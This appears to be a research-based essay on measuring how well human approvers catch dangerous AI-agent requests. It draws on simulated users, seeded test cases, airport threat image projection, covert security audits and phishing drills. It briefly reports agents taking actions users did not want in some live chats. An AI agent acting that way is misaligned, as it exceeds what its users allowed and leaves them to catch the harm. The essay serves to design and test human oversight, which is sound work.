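Simulated users can become much more lifelike. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) describes a program that writes personas, such as a distracted commuter or a customer worried about privacy. A language model repeatedly edited the program, and the versions whose conversations best matched real ones were kept. The match was measured on 19 features, including message length, politeness and how often the user pushed back. On average, the new simulated users' behaviour overlapped with real people's by 79% on these features, up from 56% for the original simulated users. Sixteen people also read conversations without knowing who had played the customer. They judged the new simulated users human 80.4% of the time, the original ones 46.5% and real people 80.0%.

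Training on these conversations also helped agents deal with real people. In 239 live chats, an agent trained partly on the new personas took an action the user didn't want in 10.2% of its chats, compared with 18.6% for one trained only on the original simulated users. However, the method required real conversations to imitate, and none of the 19 features measures whether someone would notice a dangerous request, so a model can write like a hurried developer and still read every command in full.

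The best evidence on permission decisions suggests that a simulation is a poor substitute for asking the person. *PrivacySIM* (Flemings and Annavaram, 2026) tested whether nine language models could predict the answers of 1,000 people in five published privacy studies, one of them about permissions for AI agents. The models were given a description of each person. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right 40.4% of the time, which is better than guessing, since most questions had four or five possible answers. Larger models and longer reasoning barely improved accuracy. The models did worst with people who had a lot of experience with AI, who are probably the most likely to oversee agents.

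These were answers to questionnaires, and people may click differently when a prompt interrupts their work. But testing a gate doesn't require predicting each person's decision. If a model wrongly predicted approval for some people and refusal for an equal number of others, its predicted catch rate for the group would still be right.

*When errors don't cancel*

*This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) sets out what has to be true before researchers can use a model in place of people. The model must not have learned the test scenarios from its training data, or it will do better on them than on new ones. Its errors must also be unrelated to whatever the researchers are comparing. Suppose people catch 50% of dangerous requests with both an old prompt and a new one, and a simulated approver matches their decisions on 90% of those requests. If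 all its errors with the old prompt are approving requests that people refused, and all its errors with the new prompt are refusing requests that people approved, its catch rates will be 40% and 60%. The new prompt will appear to be 20 points better, even though it made no difference to people.

Such false improvements are common. Hullman and colleagues cite a comparison of language models with people across 156 published experiments. The models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects found in people, but they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people.

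Tests that simulate people can misjudge small differences even when they get the overall ranking right. *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) tested a common way to choose between agents, in which language models play the customers and another model scores the conversations. Across 25 agent versions, the scores had a rank correlation of 0.94 with a check of whether the task was done. But when two agents' true success rates were within 10 percentage points, the scores favoured the worse one 31% of the time, compared with less than 1% for pairs that were far apart. Two drafts of a permission prompt will often be this close, so a test with a simulated approver could favour the worse draft.

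The results also depend on which users are simulated. Replacing the standard simulated customer with six personas of varying patience and trust cut the agents' average success from 0.47 to 0.27. Neither figure can be used to predict success with real customers without knowing how common each persona is.

Researchers can correct a simulation with human data. In the simplest version, people and the simulated approver judge the same random sample of requests, and the difference between them adjusts the simulation's result for a larger set:

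corrected rate = simulated rate on the large set + (human rate − simulated rate on the shared sample)

If a simulated approver stops 40% of 5,000 dangerous requests, its average bias can be corrected using a smaller sample that people also judge. If it stops 42% of 300 shared requests and people stop 25%, the corrected catch rate is 40% + (25% − 42%) = 23%. The simulated answers add little precision, however. In one study that Hullman and colleagues cite, adding 100,000 simulated decisions to 10,000 human ones gave at most the precision of 11,275 human decisions, a gain of about 13%. The gain in another study was up to 14%. At that rate, a test with 300 people would become as precise as one with about 340.

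### Calibrating a simulated approver

The correction applies to requests like those in the shared sample. Testers usually want a simulation to predict something new, such as the catch rate at a higher volume, and they can only find out whether it can by checking its predictions against a second human study that was not used to build or correct it. Bodhwani and colleagues show why the second study is necessary. Adjusting their scores to match human ratings raised the correlation with real success from 0.71 to 0.80 on the data used for the adjustment, but the correlation was only 0.68 on personas they had held back.

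A calibration could go like this:

1. List the kinds of request, volumes and prompt designs that the simulation will have to cover. Draw two separate sets of seeded cases from that list at random.
2. Run a human study with the first set. Record catches and false alarms at several points in the session.
3. Fit the simulation to the results. For a formula, this means estimating the starting reliability, the rate of decline and the floor. For a language model, it means adjusting the instructions and the mix of personas.
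4. Freeze everything, including the version of the language model, and write down the predictions for the second study.
5. Run the second study with new people and the second set of cases.
6. Report the error for each condition, the average error and whether the predictions were too high or too low.

For the average, testers can adapt the measure that Zhou and colleagues used for task success:

average error = Σ (share of trials in the condition) × |predicted rate − human rate|

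Suppose the first study shows one dangerous request to each of 600 people. The catch rate is 40% among the 200 who see it as their 10th request, 30% at the 30th and 15% at the 60th. A straight line fits these results exactly: 45% minus half a percentage point per request. The second study puts the dangerous request at the 20th, 40th or 80th place, again with 200 people each:

| Place in the session | Predicted catch rate | Human catch rate | Error (points) |
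|---|---|---|---|
| 20th | 35% | 32% | +3 |
| 40th | 25% | 27% | −2 |
| 80th | 5% | 13% | −8 |

The line's average error is 4.3 points, compared with 6.8 for a forecast that ignored fatigue and used the first study's overall rate of 28.3% throughout. Nearly all of that improvement comes from the 80th request, where the line was also least accurate. Chance could easily move each human catch rate by 5 or 6 points, so the two smaller errors may be due to chance. The largest error probably arose because human catch rates stop falling at some point while the straight line continues down, although the line is also uncertain so far beyond the first study's data. Testers could use this formula with reasonable confidence for sessions of up to 60 requests but should distrust it for longer ones.

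The simulated approver's false alarm rate also needs to be compared with that of human approvers. A simulation that predicts the catch rate well but refuses three times as many harmless requests as people do would make a gate look far more disruptive than it is.

This example took 1,200 people, slightly more than Anthropic's whole experiment. Hullman and colleagues ask whether researchers who have collected enough human data to correct a simulation still need the simulation. They probably don't if they are only comparing two prompts. Collecting that much data makes more sense for a team that wants to try dozens of rules for when the agent should ask for approval, all within the range of volumes and requests the human studies covered. If the team redesigns the prompt or switches to an agent that phrases its requests differently, it needs a new human sample before it can rely on the old error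 figure.

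## Planting test cases in live work

An organisation can plant test cases in its real queue, a few each day for years, instead of recruiting people for a study. Many airports already do this. Their X-ray screeners look for weapons that almost never appear, so software adds fictional ones.

### How threat image projection works

The software, called threat image projection, has a library of X-ray pictures of guns, knives, bombs and other prohibited items. When a passenger's bag goes through the machine, the software sometimes lays one of these pictures over the image of the bag at a random position. Airports usually do this to between 1% and 4% of bags. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) studied a European airport where the share was 2.9%. That airport had two libraries of about 1,000 pictures each and replaced at least a tenth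 of the pictures every year.

A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and a message immediately shows whether the item was fictional. If it was, the item disappears from the image and the screener inspects the bag again, because the passenger may have packed a real weapon too. If it wasn't, staff search the bag by hand or test it for traces of explosives. Screeners who miss a fictional item are also told straight away, and the miss does no harm because the item was never in the bag.

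The system records each answer under the screener's login, and the screener's score is the percentage of fictional items caught. Under European Union rules, screeners at many airports who score below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before they return to the X-ray screen (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*). Some airports also pay rewards or impose penalties based on the scores.

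The score leaves out false alarms. Screeners reject many bags for good reasons, such as an oversized bottle of liquid, and the system at the European airport kept only a total of these rejections. Without a false alarm rate, nobody can calculate d′. Some systems avoid this problem by showing complete pre-recorded images of bags with and without threats.

### How far to trust a screener's score

A gun seen from the side in a half-empty bag is much easier to spot than one seen end-on beneath a laptop. Since the software picks items and positions at random, one screener may get harder images than another. These differences even out over many images. Buser and colleagues used 1.2 million answers from 728 screeners over four years to work out how many images are needed.

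They split each screener's answers into two halves and checked whether people who scored well on one half also scored well on the other. This gives the reliability of the scores, which is the share of the variation between people's scores that reflects real differences between them. The rest is luck. If a test with reliability r becomes k times as long, its reliability becomes

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

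In the first half-year, 93 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for comparing groups. Decisions about individuals, such as who has to retrain, need a reliability of at least 0.8, which took 159 images. By the last half-year, reaching 0.8 took 324 images, and 82% of screeners had seen fewer. The average catch rate had risen so much that most screeners' scores were bunched near the top. It is unclear from the data whether they had become better at the job or had learned to recognise the images. Buser and colleagues advise replacing the easiest images once the average catch rate approaches 90%.

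Some images also look artificial. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 projected images from their own airport. Of these, 34% had a visible flaw or showed an unrealistic situation. An item might seem to pass through the heel of a shoe, or a gun might lie on top of a small purse where no attacker would put it. The problem affected 65% of images of loose items in trays but only 8% of images of bags. Screeners who learn to look for these flaws could score well without getting better at finding weapons.

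Buser and colleagues compared the scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people working for the airport tried to carry real prohibited items past the same screeners. Screeners caught 79% of these items, which was lower than their catch rate for projected images. But screeners with higher projection scores also tended to do better on the covert tests, with nearly 50% higher odds of passing for each standard deviation increase in score. So the scores are useful for ranking screeners and following trends, but a score of 90% does not mean that a screener would catch 90% of real weapons.

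### The prevalence effect

Airports also project threats to keep screeners alert, because people often miss things that they rarely see. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner demonstrated this in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005). Their volunteers searched artificial baggage images for targets, and the researchers varied how often a target was there:

| Images containing a target | Targets missed |
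|---|---|
| 50% | 7% |
| 10% | 16% |
| 1% | 30% |

When targets are rare, people mainly become less willing to say they have found one. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, both catches and false alarms fall, which is a shift in the criterion c. But people also look at fewer of the objects in each image, so they sometimes never see the target.

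Trained officers are affected too. Wolfe and other colleagues later gave newly trained US airport officers five sets of simulated bags. Threats were rare in every set but the fourth, where half the bags contained one and the officers were told after each answer whether they were right. They caught more threats in that set, and Hopkin, in *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*, reports that the improvement carried over to the final set.

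People also seem more likely to miss an item when its particular kind is rare. In a baggage-screening game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The players were not professionals, and they may have been less familiar with what the rarest items looked like.

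### When the test changes the result

Suppose a team handles 2,000 agent requests a day, of which 2 are dangerous, a prevalence of 0.1%. If testers add 20 seeded cases a day, prevalence rises to 22 / 2,020, or about 1.1%. Approvers now see dangerous-looking requests 11 times as often. If they respond as people do in visual searches, they will catch a larger share of them, so the test may improve the vigilance it is supposed to measure.

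Suppose approvers catch 50% of dangerous requests without planted test cases and 70% with them. The 70% figure holds only while the planting continues, so an organisation that tests for a month, reports 70% and stops will overstate the catch rate from then on. The figure could also be too high during the test if approvers can recognise planted cases by their style, because they may then catch 70% of those and still only 50% of the real ones.

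Seeding fewer cases disturbs the work less but makes the test take longer. With 2 seeded cases a day, prevalence would be 0.2%, but the 153 cases needed to show a miss rate below 5%, with three misses allowed, would take 77 working days instead of 8. A compromise is to assign approvers at random to a low or a high rate of seeding. If the group with fewer seeded cases also catches a smaller share of them, the catch rate without any seeding is probably lower still.

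Alternatively, the organisation can make seeding a permanent part of the gate. If seeding raised the catch rate from 50% to 70%, approvers would stop 0.4 more real dangerous requests a day. If it also raised the false alarm rate from 2% to 3%, they would refuse about 20 more harmless ones a day. Under Turan's penalties of 50 units for a miss and 1 for a needless interruption, the gain and the loss would cancel out, before counting the time approvers spend on the seeded cases. Seeding would be worth more at a gate where a miss does greater harm.

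Other remedies have a mixed record. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes several that Wolfe's group tried in 2007, including making people search more slowly and having them work in pairs. Only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also raised false alarms. Letting people correct their last answer seemed to solve the problem in one study, but according to *Influence of being videotaped on the prevalence effect during visual search*, it made little difference when the search was hard. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that larger rewards for rare targets helped people find them, although prevalence had a stronger influence than reward. According to the full title of *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, inserting test cases in a breast-screening task did not improve sensitivity over having two people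 check each image.

All of these experiments involved searching pictures, so the size of the effect may differ at a permission gate, where the approver reads commands. A burst of practice would be easy to try there. The approver could review perhaps ten requests at the start of a shift, half of them dangerous, in a practice window separate from the live queue. Testers would have to measure the catch rate both right after the practice and late in the shift.

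### Covert tests by outsiders

A projected image tests one person looking at one screen. In a covert test, someone carries a real or imitation weapon through the whole checkpoint, so the test also covers the body scanner, the pat-down and the hand search.

The best-known results come from airport screening in the United States, which the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) runs. In 2015, auditors from the inspector general's office at the Department of Homeland Security tested eight airports. In *Discussing the Transportation Security Administration's Efforts to Address Inspector General Findings*, the inspector general, Roth (2015), called the results "disappointing and troubling" and consistent across all eight airports. The figures are classified, but press reports, such as the Washington Free Beacon's *Problems Persist in TSA Efforts to Protect Air Passengers*, put the failure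 rate above 95%.

That is far worse than the scores from projected images, which averaged 88% at the airport that Riz à Porta and colleagues studied, but the two figures come from different countries and measure different things. Roth said the auditors tested the checkpoint as a whole and found failures in technology, procedures and human judgement, with some layers of security missing. The 95% failure rate therefore doesn't mean officers overlooked 95% of the weapons on their screens, since an officer has nothing to act on if a body scanner fails to raise an alarm. The European covert tests, which Buser and colleagues limited to the X-ray position, produced a much smaller gap.

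Testers can also choose hiding places that no software would pick at random. But expertise probably doesn't explain these results, because Roth said that the auditors had no special knowledge or training. Defense Daily's *TSA's Own Covert Testing Showed Failures, DHS IG Says* reports that the agency's internal tests had produced similar results, so they were not limited to one team.

*Why local tests look better*

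Test results can depend heavily on who runs the test. In 2016 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined covert tests that local TSA staff ran at their own airports. GAO's *Aviation Security* reports that TSA hired a contractor to repeat the tests at 40 airports, and officers did worse than in the local tests. Local staff had trouble finding testers whom the officers wouldn't recognise.

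GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019) compared tests run by local staff with the same tests run by headquarters staff. In each of three six-month periods, checkpoint officers caught fewer items when headquarters ran the tests, and the difference exceeded TSA's own limit for acceptable data. At one airport, the official in charge of local testing routinely stood at the checkpoint during tests. At another, an officer said that colleagues often knew about a test because the testers always used the same bag. For checked baggage, the difference was within the limit, perhaps because those officers don't meet the passenger.

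Secrecy can also fail at senior levels. Defense Daily covers a 2009 inspector general's report about a message on a TSA network that described covert testers and their methods to staff. A senior official tried to recall the message within 14 minutes but never told the inspector general that the tests had been compromised.

A separate TSA office, Inspection, runs its own covert tests, and GAO was satisfied with the quality of their results. Because word spreads quickly, the office told the airport's director only just before starting, tested several checkpoints at once and left after the first round. Testers had a cover story and could not return to an airport within a set period. The office also decided before testing which results it would exclude, such as those from officers who had already seen the same item.

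*Results that nobody can use*

Later inspector general tests again found weaknesses in officers' performance, equipment and procedures (DHS OIG, 2017; DHS OIG, *Vulnerabilities Continue to Exist in TSA's Checked Baggage Screening*, 2022). The catch rates are secret, so outsiders can't tell whether screening has improved.

Sometimes even insiders can't see the findings of covert tests. The inspector general issued another report in November 2025, after tests that raised concerns about letting passengers keep their shoes on. According to CBS News' *A security warning, buried*, the department restricted a key finding to 13 people, excluding TSA's leaders. In March 2026 the inspector general was still waiting for the agency's formal response. TSA had been slow even when it could see the findings. Its own covert testers had submitted nine vulnerabilities to a new repair process since 2015, and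 GAO found that the process had formally resolved none of them by September 2018.

### Passport desks and polling stations

Two studies of other gates planted cases in settings close to real work. Their results suggest different reasons for a miss.

In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (2014), White and colleagues asked passport officers to compare photographs with the people standing in front of them. The officers accepted 14% of the photographs that showed somebody else. In a separate comparison, they were no more accurate than students. Some officers did very well, but performance was unrelated to how long they had been in the job. The officers knew they were being tested and were looking directly at the evidence, so most of the errors probably came from the difficulty of matching unfamiliar faces rather than from inattention. Errors may be more likely in real work, because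 Weatherford, Roberson and Erickson found in *When experience does not promote expertise* (2021) that security professionals failed to detect fake identity documents when these were rare.

*Can Voters Detect Malicious Manipulation of Ballot Marking Devices?* (Bernhard et al., 2020) tested whether voters notice errors on their printed ballots. Some US polling places use machines that print a voter's choices on paper, and the voter is supposed to check the printout before it is counted. The researchers set up a realistic polling place for 241 participants and altered the machines so that every printout contained an error. Among participants who received no extra prompting, only 40% looked over their ballots and 6.6% told a poll worker that something was wrong.

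Most of these voters never looked at the printout, so making it clearer could have helped only a minority. Spoken reminders to check the ballot raised the reporting rate. So did a written list of the candidates to vote for, which gave people something to compare the printout with. A reminder would help the passport officers much less, because they were already looking. Testers who plant a case at a permission gate should therefore record whether the approver opened the details of the request, as well as whether the approver refused it.

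### A protocol for an agent-approval queue

Suppose 40 approvers share the queue of 2,000 requests a day. The following plan borrows from airport practice.

*How many cases*

Testers plant 20 dangerous cases a day for 20 working days, for a total of 400, or ten per approver. If approvers catch half of them and answers from the same person have a correlation of 0.1, the 400 cases give about as much information as 210 independent trials, and the margin of error is about 7 percentage points. This is precise enough to judge the gate but not individuals. At the airport's best rate, a reliability of 0.8 requires 159 cases per person. Each person sees one planted case every two working days, so a fair individual score would take 318 working days. Testers should report results for the team and leave individual scores out of performance reviews.

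They also plant 20 harmless cases a day, made in the same way as the dangerous ones. The share of these that approvers refuse is the false alarm rate. This rate also shows whether the planted cases look odd, because approvers would then refuse the harmless ones more often than ordinary requests.

*How varied*

The cases should cover the failures the organisation fears, such as deleting shared data, sending files to the wrong person or changing who has access. With eight categories, 400 cases allow 50 for each, enough to find a category that approvers nearly always miss. Within each category, testers can write ten cases by copying real requests and changing the one fact that matters, such as the recipient or the folder. No approver sees the same case twice. Testers should retire any case that everybody catches, and check that the ones everybody misses contain enough information for a careful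 person to refuse.

*Who knows*

Approvers know that the programme exists and what it is for, but not which requests are planted or when. Telling them this much respects the concern of Mitchell and colleagues that planting errors is a form of surveillance, and it reveals little about individual requests. A small team outside the approvers' own management keeps the list of cases, since local managers have an interest in good results and may unintentionally reveal which requests are planted. Somebody on that team has to be reachable whenever the queue is open.

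Every suspicious request that an approver refuses goes to the security desk, which checks it against the list of planted tests. If the request isn't on the list, the desk investigates it as a real incident. Without this procedure, approvers might dismiss a genuine attack as another test.

*How to keep the action from running*

1. Testers create the planted request in the queue itself, with no agent and no live command behind it. It should look exactly like a real request on the approver's screen.
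2. The program that carries out approved actions checks a hidden identifier and discards anything planted. As a second safeguard, the request refers to files, accounts or addresses that the testers control.
3. The system ignores any standing permission that the approver grants in response. Someone who clicks "always allow" on a planted deletion must not authorise real deletions later.
4. Before going live, testers run every case past a simulated approver that says yes to everything, and confirm that nothing happens.
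5. The log marks planted cases so that they do not distort ordinary approval figures or end up in data used to train agents.

If each developer approves only their own agent's requests, an extra request unrelated to the task would stand out, so testers have to replace the text of a genuine request, as Anthropic did in its experiment. Afterwards, they must return the original request to the developer for a new decision, just as a screener inspects the bag again once the fictional weapon is gone.

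*How to tell approvers afterwards*

Airport screeners find out immediately when a case was planted, which helps them learn but also reminds them that they are being tested. During a month of measurement, it is better to wait until the end of the shift to tell approvers. But an approver who has raised an alarm or interrupted other work because of a planted case should be told immediately. The testers first ask what the approver thought the action would do, then reveal the answer and point out the fact that should have led to a refusal.

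The feedback that approvers see needs careful wording. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who see threats only as projected images may assume that a bag is safe once the system reports that no image was projected. That message should make them more suspicious, because whatever they saw was really in the bag. An approver who refuses a genuine request at a permission gate should therefore see only that the security desk is looking into it.

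*What happens next*

Before testing begins, the organisation names a person to fix each weakness and sets a deadline, so that the findings are acted on. Every few months, a team that did not help write the planted cases runs its own covert test. This test starts from the agent's first step, because cases planted in the queue cannot reveal dangerous actions that never trigger a request. If approvers do much worse on the requests that reach the queue in this test than on the planted cases, the testers should check whether the planted cases have become too familiar.

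## What phishing drills measure

Many employers already plant test cases in staff inboxes. In a phishing drill, the security team sends employees a harmless imitation of a fraudulent email, unannounced, and records how they respond. Managers usually see the click rate, the share of recipients who clicked the link. This rate depends heavily on which email the team chose to send, so it can't simply be read as the workforce's miss rate.

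### Running a drill

The team first picks a message from a vendor's library or writes its own. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) describes eight monthly drills in 2023 that used ten vendor templates to test 19,789 staff at UC San Diego Health, a large hospital system. One message claimed that the recipient's email account was suspended, and another announced a change to the vacation policy.

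Next, the team decides who gets which message and when. Ho and colleagues randomly divided staff into five groups, one of which got no training after a click. They then split each group into four tracks that received the messages in different orders, so trained and untrained people faced the same messages each month.

If a phishing drill sends everyone the same email at once, the first person to recognise it may warn the whole office. In *Sustaining Cyber Awareness*, Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues (2025) spread staff over 30 random groups to make such warnings less likely. In *Phishing in Organizations*, Lain, Kostiainen and Capkun (2022) sent each person's emails at random times. But a drill with staggered emails can't directly measure how quickly staff would raise the alarm in a real mass attack, which often reaches many people at once.

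The organisation's security software can also spoil the data. Email filters quarantined nearly all the messages to two of the hospital's untrained cohorts, each for one month, and an automatic scanner clicked some of the links as a person would. Ho and colleagues excluded those cohorts' data for the affected months and the scanner's clicks.

The drill platform may then log:

- **Opening the email.** A tiny image loads when the email opens, but some email programs interfere with this.
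- **Clicking on the link.**
- **Doing something dangerous afterwards**, such as entering a password. In the study by Lain and colleagues, people did so after 73% of clicks. This figure is somewhat too high, because the company couldn't detect people who opened an attachment and went no further.
- **Reporting the email**, usually with a button in the email program. The log misses anyone who telephones the help desk instead.
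- **The time of each action**, including the first click and the first report.

Someone who clicks usually sees a page that explains the drill and points out the warning signs they missed. The hospital's untrained group saw only a "404" error page. In the companies that Tóth and colleagues studied, anyone who clicked had to finish a short course before going back to work.

Most recipients neither click nor report. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analysed 192,840 drill emails that a university sent to 19,341 employees in 17 campaigns between 2016 and 2020. Recipients clicked on 12.47% of the emails and reported 5.62%, so at least 81.9% produced neither response. Some of those recipients recognised the fraud and deleted the email, but many probably never read it, and a drill counts them as having resisted the attack too. In the campaigns that tracked opening,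 only 35% of emails registered as opened. Tóth and colleagues recorded their lowest failure rate, 2.8%, in August, when many employees were on holiday.

### How much the message matters

These are the click rates for seven of the hospital's ten messages. The last column averages the four groups that received training.

| Subject of the email | Untrained staff | Trained staff |
|---|---|---|
| Outlook password reset | 1.6% | 1.9% |
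| Problem with login account | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| Enrolment for benefits | 9.0% | 6.8% |
| Building evacuation | 11.7% | 8.6% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 18.3% |
| Dress code | 30.0% | 27.1% |
| Vacation policy | 31.0% | 30.8% |

Training lowered the click rate by an average of 1.7 percentage points across all ten messages, but changing the message could move it by 29 points. If the hospital had sent untrained staff the vacation email in January and the password email in June, its click rate would have fallen by 95%, and a manager could have mistaken that drop for an effect of training.

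A low click rate in one drill is also a poor guide to how many people will eventually click. In the hospital's first month 9.7% of staff clicked, but by the eighth month 56% had clicked at least once. Based on the published rates, that figure would have been about 65% if everyone had been equally susceptible to each message. The actual figure is lower because some people clicked repeatedly, but the small gap shows that the problem was not confined to a few careless employees.

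### The NIST Phish Scale

Steves, Greene and Theofanos (2019), of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), argued in *A Phish Scale* that organisations should expect click rates to vary with the difficulty of the email. They proposed a scale that rates how hard an email is for people to recognise as phishing. They were responding to security chiefs who had to defend their training budgets whenever click rates failed to fall. Slides from NIST list ten click rates ranging from 3.2% to 49.3%.

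The *NIST Phish Scale User Guide* (Dawkins and Jacobs, 2023) explains how to rate how hard a phishing email is to recognise. The rater first counts cues, which are features that might reveal the email as phishing or tempt someone to click. There are 23 kinds, including spelling mistakes, disguised links and time pressure, and repeated cues usually count each time. One to eight cues is "few", nine to 14 is "some" and 15 or more is "many". Fewer cues make an email harder to recognise.

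The rater then scores how well the email's story fits its recipients, which the guide calls premise alignment. Five elements each get an even number from 0 (not applicable) to 8 (extremely applicable):

premise alignment = workplace process + relevance to work + fit with current events + worry about not clicking − earlier training or warnings

A total of 10 or less is weak, 11 to 17 is medium, and 18 or more is strong. The two parts together give the rating:

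| Cues | Weak alignment | Medium alignment | Strong alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few | Moderately difficult | Very difficult | Very difficult |
| Some | Moderately to least difficult | Moderately difficult | Very difficult |
| Many | Least difficult | Moderately difficult | Moderately difficult |

*An example*

Suppose a company called Northfield sends its staff this drill two days before payday. The sender is "Payroll Office" at northfield-hr.com, an address that resembles the company's own. The email begins "Dear colleague" and says the recipient's salary will arrive late unless they sign in to the staff portal with their password by 5 p.m. that day. The words "staff portal" hide a link to the false address. The email has no company logo, and no name or telephone number at the end.

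The worksheet gives 11 cues, which puts the email in the "some" category: the imitation domain in the sender's address and again in the link, the hidden link, the missing logo, the impersonal greeting, the missing contact details, the request for a password, the deadline, the threat of late pay, the imitation of a business process, and the apparent authority of the sender.

For premise alignment, a rater might give 6 for workplace process, because payroll emails staff, and 4 for relevance, because pay matters to everyone but is not part of most people's work. The rater might add 6 because payday is close and another 6 for the threat of late pay, then subtract 4 because staff have had general phishing training but no warning about payroll fraud. The total is 6 + 4 + 6 + 6 − 4 = 18, which is strong alignment, so the email is very difficult to detect.

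A second rater who thought the training deserved 6 would get 16, which rates the email as only moderately difficult. At least two people should therefore rate each message separately and resolve any disagreements. Because of the training element, the same email can also get an easier rating after staff take a course. A team comparing drills before and after training should keep that element fixed, or the change in rating will hide part of the training's effect.

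*Testing the scale*

Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, used the scale in a drill at a US financial technology company. Each of 12,511 employees received one email, chosen at random from 19 templates that the company's security staff had rated. Rozema and Davis left out upsetting subjects such as family emergencies. Employees clicked on 7.0% of the easy emails, 8.7% of the medium ones and 15.0% of the hard ones. The company could have cut its overall click rate from 10.4% to 7.0% by sending only easy emails.

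The scale puts messages in roughly the right order, but each band covers a wide range of difficulty. The hard emails got about twice as many clicks as the easy ones, while the hospital's most successful message got 17 times as many as its least successful. Language models may also make the cue count less useful, since they can write phishing emails without the mistakes that raters look for. To compare two groups of people, it is safer to send both groups the same messages, chosen at random, as Ho and colleagues did. Difficulty then affects both groups equally, even if the ratings are wrong.

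### Does training help?

Three large studies assigned training at random and reached different results.

| Study | Training | Click rate with training | Click rate without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Page shown after a click | 12.0% | 13.8% |
| Lain and colleagues | Page shown after a click | 6.1% | 5.2% |
| Rozema and Davis | Compulsory course before the drill | 10.5% | 9.8% |

(The hospital's figures are simple averages over its ten messages.)

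At the hospital, training reduced clicks slightly. One reason the effect was small is that few people absorbed the training. Only those who clicked saw the training page, over half of the visits lasted less than ten seconds, and people finished the training in only 24% of them. More than three-quarters of the staff assigned to training therefore never finished a single session. The hospital's compulsory annual security course, which was separate, didn't seem to help. People who had just taken it clicked about as often as those who had taken it a year earlier.

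Lain and colleagues found that training made employees more susceptible to phishing. They followed 14,733 employees of a large logistics, finance and transport company for 15 months and sent each of them eight simulated phishing emails. The half assigned to training clicked 3,593 times and the other half 3,087 times. The training group also entered passwords or took other dangerous actions more often. A false sense of security might explain this. Of the people who remembered the training page in a later survey, 43% said it had made them feel safe. But only 151 of the 1,000 people invited completed that survey, so the explanation is tentative.

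Warnings worked much better in the same experiment. A short banner saying that an email looked suspicious cut clicks from 3,964 to 1,427, and a longer one that listed the reasons cut them to 1,289, which was not significantly better. These results may overstate the banners' effect, because the company put them only on drill emails and some employees could have learned that a banner meant a test. A banner that also appeared on legitimate emails would probably be less effective.

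Rozema and Davis found no significant effect on clicks or reports, and concluded that training doesn't work. But their untrained group had only 462 people, because the company needed nearly everybody to take the course on time. With so few, the 95% interval for the effect runs from about 2 percentage points fewer clicks to 3.5 points more, which is compatible with the small benefit at the hospital.

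They also found signs that training helped more with hard emails than with easy ones, by 9 to 10 percentage points. They call the overall interaction between training and difficulty non-significant, although its p-value was 0.014. But probably fewer than 200 untrained people received a hard email, and at the hospital, training made almost no difference to the most tempting message. An earlier finding by the same researchers had also shrunk in a larger sample. Their poster *Does Phishing Training Work?* (Rozema and Davis, 2025) reported that interactive training raised reporting by 37%, based on about 4,000 people. In the full study, the increase was about 11% and could easily have been chance.

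### When a click triggers the training

Most organisations show the training page to everyone who clicks, instead of randomising who sees it, then look at whether those people click in the next drill. In the university's records, people who had clicked on one email clicked on the next 20.0% of the time, compared with 9.3% for people who hadn't. These figures make it look as if the training failed, or even backfired.

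But the two groups already differed before the training. Suppose that one employee in ten clicks on 40% of drill emails, everybody else clicks on 7%, and neither clicking nor training changes these rates. Many of the people who click in the first drill will come from the susceptible tenth, so 19.8% of those who clicked will click again in the second drill, compared with 9.2% of those who didn't. These percentages match the university's figures almost exactly.

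Hydari and colleagues tried to separate the effect of a click from the kind of person who clicks. They used several statistical methods on the same records:

| Method | Estimated change in the chance of clicking next time |
|---|---|
| Allow only for which email comes next | +11.6 points |
| Also weight people by their earlier behaviour | +9.8 points |
| Compare each person with their own average | −8.8 points |
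| Model lasting differences between people | +1.4 points |
| Combine the weighting with a simpler model of lasting differences | +7.1 points |

The negative figure is a statistical artefact. A click raises that person's average, so their behaviour in other drills looks better by comparison. With about ten drills per person, this bias can reach roughly ten points, enough to produce the whole apparent improvement. An organisation using this common method would conclude that its training worked very well.

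Hydari and colleagues think the true effect plausibly lies between 1.4 and 7.1 points. Both figures depend on how well the models capture lasting differences between people, so they are not strict limits. If the lower figure is right, nearly 90% of the apparent effect comes from which people click rather than from how clicking changes them.

Even a precise estimate wouldn't show whether the training page was harmful. Everyone who clicked saw a page, so the estimate combines the effect of clicking with the effect of the lesson. Perhaps clicking without any lesson would have raised the risk more. To separate the two effects, the university would have needed a group that clicked and saw no lesson, like the untrained groups at the hospital and the logistics company.

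An earlier click raised the chance of another by about 4 percentage points when the next email used none of the same persuasive tactics, and by 11 when the tactics were identical. The effect almost disappeared after pages that explained the emotions or mental shortcuts the email had exploited and told people how to report the next one. That design is promising, but the university tied each page to a particular campaign instead of assigning pages at random, so something else about those campaigns may explain the result.

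### Results that favour training

Tóth and colleagues reported the most encouraging recent result. Over 12 months they sent more than 13,000 emails to about 1,300 employees of 20 European companies. The share of emails that led to an unsafe action fell from 8.5% in January, before the training began, to an average of 4.2% in the study's last three months. They attribute the drop to the compulsory lessons, which Lain and colleagues had not tested.

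However, the study had no untrained group, and nobody received the same template twice. Failure rates for the 31 templates ranged from 0% to 36%, so a change in the mix of emails could have produced much of the decline. Employees may also have learned to recognise drills in general, which would help less against a real attack that looked different.

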